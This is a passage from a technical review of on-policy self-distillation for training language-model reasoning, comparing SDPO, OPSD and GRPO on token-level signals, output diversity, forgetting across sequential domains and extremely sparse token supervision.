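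Training on programming only slightly lowered performance on other tasks. The average of four held-out scores fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Learning several tasks in succession is a harder test of whether a model keeps its other abilities.

SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that SDPO makes reasoning more efficient. That is fair when the hesitation is circular, as it was here, but hesitation sometimes leads a model to find its mistakes.

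### When the cap reverses the correction

OPSD's cap on vocabulary entries can itself cause a collapse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Clipping Reverses Correction*, prove that it can push the student away from the teacher. Suppose a student has begun to repeat a phrase. It gives a probability of 0.7 to copying the phrase again and 0.3 to a token that leaves the loop, while the teacher gives these 0.4 and 0.6. The contributions to forward KL are

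leave: 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.42

copy: 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.22

With the usual cap of 0.05, the contribution from leaving the loop stays at 0.05 even if the student becomes less likely to leave. The contribution from copying keeps falling as the student copies more. If the student's probability of copying rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the uncapped forward KL rises from 0.19 to 0.75, but the capped loss falls from −0.17 to −0.27. Training to lower the capped loss therefore reinforces the loop.

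Huang and colleagues did four pairs of Qwen3-4B training runs, each lasting 200 updates, and the runs in a pair differed only in the cap. One pair used Zhao and colleagues' preferred setup, in which the teacher's prompt turns on Qwen3's long-deliberation "thinking mode" and the student's prompt turns it off. Over the last 25 updates, 381 of 750 answers in the capped run ended in an endless loop, compared with one in the uncapped run. In the other three pairs, the capped runs each produced between 26 and 155 such answers, and the uncapped runs each produced at most two.

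This seems to contradict the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the cap prevents collapse. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) found the same when it applied self-distillation to diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. Without the cap, training began to collapse around step 150. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues stopped answers at 1,024 tokens and training at 100 steps, while answers in three of the four pairs trained by Huang and colleagues could reach 18,432 tokens, which leaves far more room for a loop. The cap can limit the influence of style words and still reverse the correction once a model starts repeating itself.

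Removing the cap was not enough to make training succeed. None of the eight runs clearly beat the starting model on AIME 2025, and two of the uncapped runs lost accuracy even though they rarely looped. Something else in the teacher's signal must have hurt them.

### What the token signal measures

The teacher and student in self-distillation start with the same weights, so their predictions differ mainly because of the privileged information. For a token yₜ, the signal is

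signal = ln P(yₜ | problem, text so far, solution) − ln P(yₜ | problem, text so far)

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) identifies this as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. By Bayes' rule, it also equals

ln P(solution | problem, text including yₜ) − ln P(solution | problem, text before yₜ)

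This second form is exact only if all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution, which a language model only approximates, but it gives the clearest interpretation. A token scores well if it makes the shown solution easier to predict and badly if it makes it harder, and the formula has no term for correctness.

Suppose the student has just finished a line of algebra. The probabilities here are invented:

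| Next token | Student | Teacher with the solution | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.50 | 0.80 | ln(0.80/0.50) = +0.47 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.02 | ln(0.02/0.20) = −2.30 |

The teacher assigns a low probability to "Wait" because the solution in its prompt already shows how to continue. The student doesn't have the solution, so rereading the line may be its only chance to catch a mistake. Each update toward the teacher's behavior makes the student sound more certain without giving it the knowledge that justified the teacher's certainty. According to Robert and Qader, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed that a teacher given too much information expressed less uncertainty, the student came to express less as well, and performance outside the training domain collapsed.

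### Thinking models get worse

The damage should be largest in models that rely on long deliberation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. They sampled 16 answers of up to 38,912 tokens for each of 90 competition problems.

| Model | Before | After self-distillation | Relative change |
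|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

A control experiment makes it unlikely that the models got worse mainly because training cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and they forgot how to reason at length. Under the same token limit, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B taught it without seeing the solution. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the student instead fell from 37.2% to 35.0%.

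The losses appeared only when the token limit at test time was large. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did the same or worse, and their answers were much shorter. When Kaur and colleagues had the informed teacher generate answers, those were also short, but its pass@k stayed high because it had the solution. The student learned to write short answers more reliably than it learned to write correct ones.

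Kaur and colleagues traced the change to "forks", positions where even the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. With the full solution in view, the median share of forks in a thinking model's answers fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. The share stayed near 6% in an instruction-tuned model, which answers without long deliberation. At points where the student reconsidered its work, an ordinary teacher favored words such as "wait", while an informed one penalized them. After training, the thinking models checked, backtracked and hedged less often, even after accounting for their shorter answers.

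A difference in training setup helps reconcile these results with those of Zhao and colleagues, who turned thinking mode off while the student wrote its training answers. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its average barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%, much like the 61.2% and 61.4% that Zhao and colleagues reported for that model at step 100. Self-distillation without thinking mode seems safe for this model, but it taught the model very little.

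The harm is not universal either. On Countdown, a number puzzle, OLMo-7B-Think improved from 67.9% to 69.5%, while Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. Two instruction-tuned models each gained about half a percentage point.

### Common solutions crowd out rare ones

SDPO often shows the teacher one of the student's own correct answers, and this creates another problem. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared the policies that reinforcement learning and self-distillation would reach if each optimized its objective perfectly. With π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of an answer y, and β for the strength of a KL penalty toward that model, the two are

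outcome reward: π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

self-distillation: π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(I(y)/(1+β))

R(y) is the reward for an answer y, and I(y) is the average pointwise mutual information between y and the demonstrations given to the teacher. Two correct answers have the same R, so the outcome reward leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. But I can differ between them, because the teacher assigns higher probability to answers that resemble its demonstration.

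As an invented example, take two correct methods, A and B:

| Method | Starting model | Teacher shown A | Teacher shown B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The student uses A three times as often as B, so three out of four demonstrations show A. With β at zero, the average mutual information is +0.13 for A and −0.77 for B, and the ratio of A to B grows from 3 to about 7.3. The next round of demonstrations will contain even more of A. If the teacher saw A and B equally often, the ratio would stay at 3. Forward KL would reduce this growth, because its best policy is the plain average of the teacher's probabilities, which gives a ratio of 4.

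Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that training with outcome rewards also narrows a model in practice, but they claim that self-distillation adds a narrowing pressure that would remain even with perfect optimization. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO with any KL penalty kept using both groups, while self-distillation settled on the group that was slightly more likely under the starting model, however strong the penalty was.

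Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with both short and long routes to the target. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional graphs. It also used the fewest distinct kinds of route. When they cut connections on the way to one of the two targets, the model failed completely.

The earlier result with Qwen3-8B, in which self-distillation lowered pass@16 even though token entropy stayed higher than with GRPO, fits this account.

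### Checking whether the scores track success

The mutual-information account implies that self-distillation should work where answers that resemble the solution also tend to be right. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe the ideal case, in which one could compare a token's probability in successful answers with its probability in failed ones. The log of that ratio would equal the change in the log-odds of success. A token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% would score ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) = +1.39. A hint in a prompt only roughly approximates this comparison, so the quality of the approximation needs testing.

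Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each answer, an outside model wrote one helpful explanation and one that was plausible but wrong. Each token's score was the difference between its log-probability with the helpful explanation in view and its log-probability with the wrong one in view. On AIME 2025, these scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. Using explanations written for a different answer to the same problem did not reliably help. The researchers also tried five ways of adding the scores to reinforcement learning. The resulting models reached 24.2% to 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone.

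The outcome was different when they trained Qwen3-8B on biology questions with SDPO and put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. The scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, and held-out accuracy improved by 26.8% to 28.0%. The two experiments differ in model, subject, hint and algorithm, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. But the ranking test correctly indicated whether training would help in both, and a developer can run it on sampled answers before training on the scores.

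### Showing the teacher less, or something else

If the full solution causes the harm, showing the teacher less of the solution might reduce it. Kaur and colleagues tried giving the teacher only the final answer. The thinking models then stayed closer to their original accuracy at long token limits but gained less at short ones.

Other remedies try to keep more of the benefit, and Robert and Qader's review collects their results. A method called AR-OPD computes the teacher's probabilities twice, with the first half of the solution in view and with all of it, and sets the student a target between the two:

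target = half-solution probability + 0.6 · (full-solution probability − half-solution probability)

If "Wait" has a probability of 0.15 given half the solution and 0.02 given all of it, the target is 0.072. The student still learns to hesitate less, but it hesitates more than a model given the full solution would. Training on such targets reduced the student's use of shortcuts that depend on the hidden solution by more than 20%.

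Kara and Ersoy (2026) replaced the reference solution with a critique that copies the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. A reference solution changes the teacher's predictions at every token, even in correct steps, because it is written differently from the student's answer. The critique changes them mainly where the student's reasoning fails. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than self-distillation with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. However, it needs a separate critic model, so the student no longer learns only from itself.

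The amount of help the teacher gets can also vary over time. In ATESD, a small controller gives the teacher less of the solution when the student is learning quickly and more when progress stalls. This added 0.95 to 2.33 points across three Qwen3 models.

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* reverses the update, so the student moves away from the informed teacher. In the earlier example, "Wait" would become more likely and "So" less likely. Robert and Qader consider it the only proposed correction to the training update that directly targets the mutual-information problem. The risk is that the teacher also favours some tokens because they are right, and the student would move away from those too. Adding an outcome reward can limit this damage.

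Adding information to the teacher's prompt can hurt the student even when it doesn't reveal a solution. When Hübotter and colleagues included the student's original attempt, the teacher became biased toward that attempt. The student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5% and its entropy from 0.38 to 0.23.

Robert and Qader treat it as established that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it when working alone. This rule explains why hints about method can work better than answers. In one comparison they cite, a student scored 63.0 on a general knowledge test when its teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer and 71.3 when it had hints for each step. That experiment was not self-distillation, though, because the teacher was a stronger model. The rule is also hard to square with the finding that the final answer alone did less harm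 than a full solution. Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest hint, but they describe their ranking as only partly supported.

The content of the solution may matter less than these remedies assume. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ichihara and colleagues (2026) in which the student kept much of the usual gain even when the teacher saw a worked solution to a different problem, sometimes a deliberately corrupted solution. Part of OPSD's benefit may therefore resemble the improvement from random rewards.

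Most of the work that Robert and Qader reviewed relies on a single model family, Qwen. They recommend repeating the results on other families and adding a control run in which the teacher sees a random or empty hint. Without that control, a gain of one or two points from a better hint is hard to distinguish from the effect of having any hint at all.

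## Learning four domains in sequence: dense self-distillation against outcome reward

Most of the self-distillation runs described so far taught a model one subject. Developers usually teach several in turn, and each stage can damage skills from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. By January 2026, several groups had evidence that a model forgets less when it trains on its own text, whether the feedback is sparse or dense. In a July 2026 test over four subjects, however, dense self-distillation eroded earlier skills and in one version destroyed the model, while GRPO kept improving it.

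### Why outcome rewards forget less than written examples

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. A run that learns little also tends to forget little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. With GRPO, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores dropped, most sharply after training on mathematics.

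Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by forward KL on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. An invented example shows why two equally successful models can differ in distance:

| Answer | Starting model | Policy X | Policy Y |
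|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B (right) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C (right) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

X and Y both succeed 80% of the time, but forward KL from the starting model is 0.38 for X and 0.79 for Y. X keeps the starting model's three-to-one ratio of B to C, as an ideal outcome reward would. Training on written examples that all use C would pull the model toward Y. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove, under simplifying conditions, that training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful policy nearest the starting model.

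Two of their tests separate the effect of the training targets from that of the training method. In the image task, they found the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Since supervised fine-tuning provides a dense signal, these results suggest that a dense signal need not cause forgetting if its targets are close to what the model already does.

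### The case for dense feedback

After training on company documents weakened Qwen3-8B's instruction following, Thinking Machines used dense feedback to repair it. The lab distilled the original model into the weakened one, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
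| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost skill, and knowledge of the documents rose as well. The fixed teacher probably helped. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, possibly because each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution and these small errors accumulate. With a fixed teacher, the student's target stays the same. But this repair requires a copy of the model saved before the damage and prompts that exercise the lost skill.

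The small average losses that Hübotter and colleagues found after training Qwen3-8B on programming with SDPO, their self-distillation method, break down as follows:

| Model | Programming | Instruction following | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Supervised on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
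| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

SDPO learned more than GRPO and scored higher on all four other tests, though by at most one point on each. This is stronger evidence that SDPO did no extra harm than that it protects a model, and it comes from only one training task.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained a single Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. Their method, SDFT, gives the teacher an expert's answer to each question. With SDFT, the model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, but with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, it lost each skill once the next stage began. On tool use, access to the expert's answer raised the teacher's success rate from 42% to 100%, yet the teacher stayed closer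 to the original model (0.68 nats) than a fine-tuned model did (1.26 nats).

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues did not compare SDFT with GRPO, because SDFT is meant for tasks without a reward function. They did try Thinking Machines' method for repairing a model after supervised training, and found that it recovered only part of the lost ability. Some students trained with SDFT began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because the teacher had the answer in its prompt and used that phrase to refer to it. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens suppressed the phrase.

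### GRPO and SDPO over four stages

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Each stage lasted 50 steps, except coding, which lasted 20. SDPO's teacher received a correct solution that the model had written earlier. The teacher's weights were frozen in one version and moved 5% of the way toward the student's weights after every step in another.

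| After training on | AIME: GRPO | AIME: frozen teacher | AIME: moving teacher | Tool use: GRPO | Tool use: frozen teacher | Tool use: moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.71 | 32.71 | 32.71 | 48.90 | 48.90 | 48.90 |
| Mathematics | 44.67 | 56.42 | 34.38 | 50.48 | 52.06 | 53.31 |
| Science | 54.88 | 49.29 | 21.25 | 52.06 | 48.49 | 30.15 |
| Tool use | 56.21 | 41.13 | 0.00 | 58.71 | 37.35 | 0.00 |
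| Coding | 57.29 | 34.38 | 0.00 | 57.72 | 9.93 | 0.00 |

With the frozen teacher, SDPO had a large lead on AIME after the first stage, then lost nearly all of its gain. Its average over ten tests fell from 61.60 at the start to 52.55 at the end. GRPO's average rose to 69.90, and it finished above its starting score on every test. SDPO with a moving teacher scored close to zero on every test after the third stage.

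With the frozen teacher, the tool-use score fell from 48.49 to 37.35 during the tool-use stage itself, so forgetting does not explain all of the damage. The same method raised the score from 48.90 to 55.51 when the model trained only on tool use, so the first two stages had apparently made the model worse at learning a new subject. The model did keep its science skills, ending at 70.71 on the science test compared with 61.85 for GRPO.

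The early lead on AIME may also reflect little gain in mathematical ability. Kaur and colleagues measured 72.0% for the same starting model on competition problems when answers could reach 38,912 tokens. Wang and colleagues limited training answers to 14,336 tokens. If they tested with a similar limit, many wrong answers were probably unfinished. SDPO training on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.63, almost as much as training on mathematics did, which suggests the model had mostly learned to finish sooner.

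The two methods used different settings, which weakens the comparison. SDPO ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate and used four times as many questions per step. Both used AdamW, where the learning rate largely determines how far the weights can move in one step. Wang and colleagues took the learning rates from the SDPO paper's recommendations, so the comparison is a fair test of the published recipes but a poor test of reward density alone. GRPO still learned despite its lower learning rate, and its final AIME score was slightly above SDPO's best.

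Wang and colleagues repeated the sequence on two other models. With Olmo-3-7B-Think, frozen-teacher SDPO slipped from an average of 46.03 to 45.62, while GRPO reached 59.88. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, over the first three subjects, SDPO fell from 51.61 to 11.63 and GRPO rose to 71.84. GRPO therefore outperformed SDPO in two model families, and in models with and without a separate reasoning phase, but the size of SDPO's decline varied greatly.

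### A formatting habit that took over

The moving-teacher model ended up repeating "\boxed", the command that puts a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had required boxed answers, but the model kept producing the command on tool-use tasks, which call for the name of a tool and its inputs instead.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop between student and teacher. The student writes the marker too often, the teacher's weights move toward the student's, and the teacher then gives the marker a higher probability, which reinforces it in the student. The measured gap between teacher and student fell sharply during the tool-use stage, probably because both models now gave the marker too high a probability, although a small gap normally suggests that distillation is going well.

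Changing the order of domains prevented the total collapse, but with coding as the third stage, AIME still fell to 17.09 and tool use to 0.74. When Wang and colleagues kept the original order and randomly excluded 75% of tokens from the loss, the average after three stages was 23.51 instead of 0.05. This is some evidence that density made the loop worse, since the source of the scores was the same. The average was still far below its starting value, so using a sparser signal did not solve the problem.

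### Refreshing the teacher, then freezing it

The 5% rate is fast; Hübotter and colleagues had used 1%. When Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, rates of 0.5% and 1% gave AIME scores of 57.92 and 56.04, close to the frozen teacher's 56.42, but the score fell to 52.71 at 2% and 34.38 at 5%. The best rate differed in tool-use training, where the frozen teacher gave the highest average over six tests and the 5% teacher came second.

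A frozen teacher becomes outdated as the student improves, while a moving one can pass the student's latest mistakes back to it. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between. They compared a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at every step with one that moved 40% of the way every ten steps, because ten 5% moves toward a fixed student cover about 40% of the distance (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

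| Teacher in mathematics training | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen throughout | 56.42 | 71.88 |
| Moves 5% every step | 34.38 | 65.34 |
| Moves 40% every ten steps | 55.00 | 71.84 |
| Copies the student every ten steps | 57.50 | 72.94 |

The third teacher moved about as far as the second but caused almost none of the harm. The fourth moved even further and gave the best results. The harm therefore came from updating the teacher continuously rather than from using recent weights. A plausible reason is that a teacher updated at every step starts to pick up the student's new quirks, while one frozen for ten steps can still correct them.

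Refreshing the teacher gained only about one point on average over keeping it permanently frozen. These results also come from training on mathematics alone, where the frozen teacher looked fine too, so they do not show that refreshing would keep working as a model learns four subjects in sequence.

### Why supervising the reasoning helped tool use

In the main runs on the thinking model, SDPO supervised only the text after the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried supervising the reasoning itself, so that the same frozen teacher scored many more tokens. After mathematics training, this lowered the AIME score from 56.42 to 38.13. After tool-use training, it raised the score on a separate function-calling test from 76.04 to 80.62 and AIME from 47.71 to 53.34, but lowered GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 60.73 to 56.69.

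Their explanation is that tool-use reasoning is short and tightly constrained by the available tools, so most of its tokens affect the result. A long mathematical derivation contains repeated checks, false starts and habits of phrasing, and many derivations would work. A teacher given one solution still scores all of those tokens. Supervising the reasoning in mathematics also made answers longer and raised entropy. If a tight token limit caused many of the original failures, longer answers would lower the score even if the reasoning was no worse.

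With the 5% teacher, supervising the reasoning cut the AIME score after mathematics training from 34.38 to 8.13. In the four-subject sequence with a frozen teacher, it lowered the final average from 52.55 to 42.84. In both cases, more supervision made an unreliable signal more harmful. This may also help explain why Qwen3-4B-Instruct did so badly, because that model does not mark its reasoning separately and SDPO therefore always supervises all of it.

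### What the drift measurements can explain

Wang and colleagues then measured how far each method had changed the model. They broke each weight matrix down into directions, each with a strength, and tracked how much the strengths changed and how far the main directions rotated. They also checked whether the matrix's most important entries stayed the same. GRPO changed the model least, with nearly 99.9% overlap in those entries. SDPO with a frozen teacher changed it more, SDPO with the 5% teacher changed it more still, and SDPO with supervised reasoning changed it most. The content of the models' answers also shifted more under SDPO than under GRPO.

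The tenfold difference in learning rate could produce much of this gap. Weight changes also predict forgetting poorly. In the image task from *RL's Razor*, they explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for forward KL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured how much training disrupts the internal circuits behind existing skills, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly. Output KL did not fully predict forgetting in that work.

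Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovers some of the performance that SDPO loses. After mathematics training, an equal average of the two scored 3.5 points higher on GPQA than the trained model, but 4.75 points lower on AIME.

The theoretical argument in *Denser ≠ Better* builds on the nearest-policy idea. Suppose a teacher induces some policy T, and N is the policy with the same success rate that lies nearest to the starting model P. Wang and colleagues prove that

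KL(T ‖ P) − KL(N ‖ P) = KL(T ‖ N)

The right side cannot be negative, so a student that copies the teacher perfectly moves at least as far as it needs to. In the earlier example, N is policy X, and T is policy Y because the teacher has seen a solution that uses method C. T is 1.03 from the starting model and N is 0.33. The excess of 0.70 comes entirely from preferring C to B, which does not increase the success rate.

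The argument explains why training on a model's own text does not guarantee a small change, since the teacher still sets the target behaviour in the situations the student generates. The argument is less informative about GRPO, because it compares SDPO with an ideal policy that GRPO only approximates. It also applies equally to SDFT, even though the model trained with SDFT kept its three skills. The theorem shows that an excess exists for both SDPO and SDFT, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

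### GRPO can forget too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found substantial forgetting with outcome rewards. They trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. With GRPO, the model averaged 59.34 when tested on each task right after training on it, but 48.46 on the same tasks after training on all five. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell further, from 62.77 to 40.30.

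They argue that *RL's Razor* measures KL in the wrong place. What matters is how much the model's behaviour changes on old tasks, and KL on the new task reflects this only if the tasks are similar. With B for the range of possible rewards, H for the maximum answer length and D for the average KL per token on the old task, they prove

change in old-task performance ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

The bound is loose. For 1,000-token answers and a D of only 0.001, it allows a change of 71% of the reward range. But it explains why a penalty on the current task may fail to protect earlier ones. Adding such a penalty to GRPO raised the final average to 52.15 with this model, but Luo, Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain across three model sizes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that the usual penalty had only a modest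 effect.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a more favourable result in robotics. Models that turn images and instructions into robot actions forgot little when they learned tasks in sequence through reinforcement learning, but forgot heavily when trained with supervised fine-tuning instead.

### How both sets of results can hold

The number of domains explains much of the disagreement about SDPO. Wang and colleagues' results after training on coding alone agree with those of Hübotter and colleagues, with frozen-teacher SDPO averaging 66.2 over the ten tests and GRPO 62.0. After mathematics alone, the two methods were level. The large gap appeared only from the third stage of the sequence, so a forgetting test after one task can miss the problem.

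The baselines also differ. SDFT did better than supervised fine-tuning, while SDPO did worse than GRPO, so the two results don't conflict. In the sequence with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning ended at zero on every test, below even SDPO's 11.63.

SDFT also used a slowly moving average of the student as its teacher, so a moving teacher alone does not make sequential learning fail. One important difference may be the source of the teacher's extra information. SDFT uses an expert's answer, which gives the teacher a reference point that does not drift with the student. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models this teacher as a blend of the student's running average and the expert demonstration. If the demonstration has no influence, the teacher is only a delayed copy of the student. SDPO's solutions come from the student, so they can carry its existing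 patterns back into training, and the checker removes only those that make an answer wrong.

The similarity between subjects probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between training and test questions and found that SDPO usually helped on very similar and very different tests, with the largest losses in between. For example, scores on a logic-puzzle test fell by 7.12 points after mathematics training but rose by 8.18 points after the more distant science training. They suggest that a partly related skill is close enough for the update to change it but too different to benefit. However, four of their six examples of losses at medium distance involve GPQA, so the pattern may partly reflect something particular to that test.

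## How many tokens need to be supervised

In *Denser ≠ Better*, randomly discarding three quarters of the token scores reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Other researchers have discarded far more in runs where dense feedback was working, to test whether its benefit depends on covering every token. In the most extreme case, student models learned from one or two tokens per answer and usually did about as well as with full distillation.

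### Forking tokens in outcome-reward training

The idea was first tried with outcome rewards. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's next-token probabilities over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and most of these completed a word or a formula. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Wang and colleagues call these "forking tokens" because they often determine which direction the reasoning takes next. They include "wait", "however" and "suppose".

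"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" reports training three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on all tokens. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.79 points higher than when trained on all tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 11.04 points higher. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

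The update rule explains part of this. If a token has probability p and advantage A, the update changes its raw score in proportion to A · (1 − p). The factor 1 − p is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.3 and 0.001 for a token with probability 0.999. Outcome rewards usually give every token in an answer the same A, so near-certain tokens contribute little even when they are supervised. Wang and colleagues also found that keeping about 20% of tokens preserved more entropy than keeping 10%, 50% or all of them, and they think this helped the models explore.

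Entropy is a poorer guide in distillation, where A differs from token to token. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the teacher considers it nearly impossible, so that A is −16. The change is −16 · 0.05 = −0.8, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.3 · 0.7 = −0.21 for an uncertain token with a probability of 0.3 and A = −0.3. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that both kinds of token are useful. Training on half the tokens, sampled by entropy, matched or beat training on all of them. Training on fewer than 10% of tokens, chosen because the student was confident and the teacher disagreed, nearly matched full training. A rule based on entropy alone would skip almost all of these tokens.

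### One or two tokens per answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, using nine teacher–student pairs from the Qwen3 family. The student wrote one answer of up to 8,192 tokens to each mathematics problem, and the teacher scored every token in the usual way. A mask then set the loss to zero for nearly all of these tokens.

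One rule kept only the token with the highest advantage, another kept only the one with the lowest, and a third kept both. The highest advantage was typically above 3, so the teacher gave that token at least 20 times the probability the student did. The lowest was typically below −16, where the teacher's probability was about nine million times lower than the student's. As controls, Liu and colleagues kept one random token per answer, or gave each token a 0.1% chance of being kept, which left three or four per answer.

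The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, with eight attempts per problem. The first four teachers are versions of Qwen3-4B-Base that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO for one or five passes over the data.

| Student | Teacher | Before | All tokens | One random token | Random 0.1% | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B-Base | 4B, one pass | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
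| 1.7B-Base | 4B, five passes | 1.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 4B-Base | 4B, one pass | 6.1 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 4B-Base | 4B, five passes | 6.1 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| 1.7B | 4B-Instruct | 8.7 | 26.1 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| 1.7B | 30B-A3B-Instruct | 8.7 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| 4B | 30B-A3B-Instruct | 19.2 | 47.6 | 32.9 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 8B | 30B-A3B-Instruct | 19.3 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
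| 8B | 4B-Instruct | 19.3 | 47.5 | 29.9 | 44.4 | 49.3 |

Keeping the highest and lowest tokens beat full distillation in six pairs, tied in one and lost in two. Its average score across all nine pairs was 27.4, compared with 26.4 for full distillation, a gap small enough to be noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that some sparse rule matches or beats full distillation in every pair, but this requires choosing the best of several rules for each pair after seeing the results. Even then, the best of their main rules scored only 5.8 in the second pair, while full distillation scored 7.5.

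The random controls are more surprising, because one random token per answer achieved about half the gain of full distillation on average, and a random 0.1% of tokens achieved about 90%. A random token gives the same average update as the full set, apart from its scale, which AdamW largely cancels out, but the update is much noisier. Most of the dense signal was therefore redundant in these runs. The one clear exception was the 4B base model trained by the five-pass teacher, where the random 0.1% achieved only about half the full gain.

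The best sparse runs did not succeed just by imitating the teacher more closely. In the last pair, keeping only the highest-scoring token increased the reverse KL between student and teacher from 0.268 to 1.116, but the student still reached 48.1%, slightly above the teacher's 46.8%.

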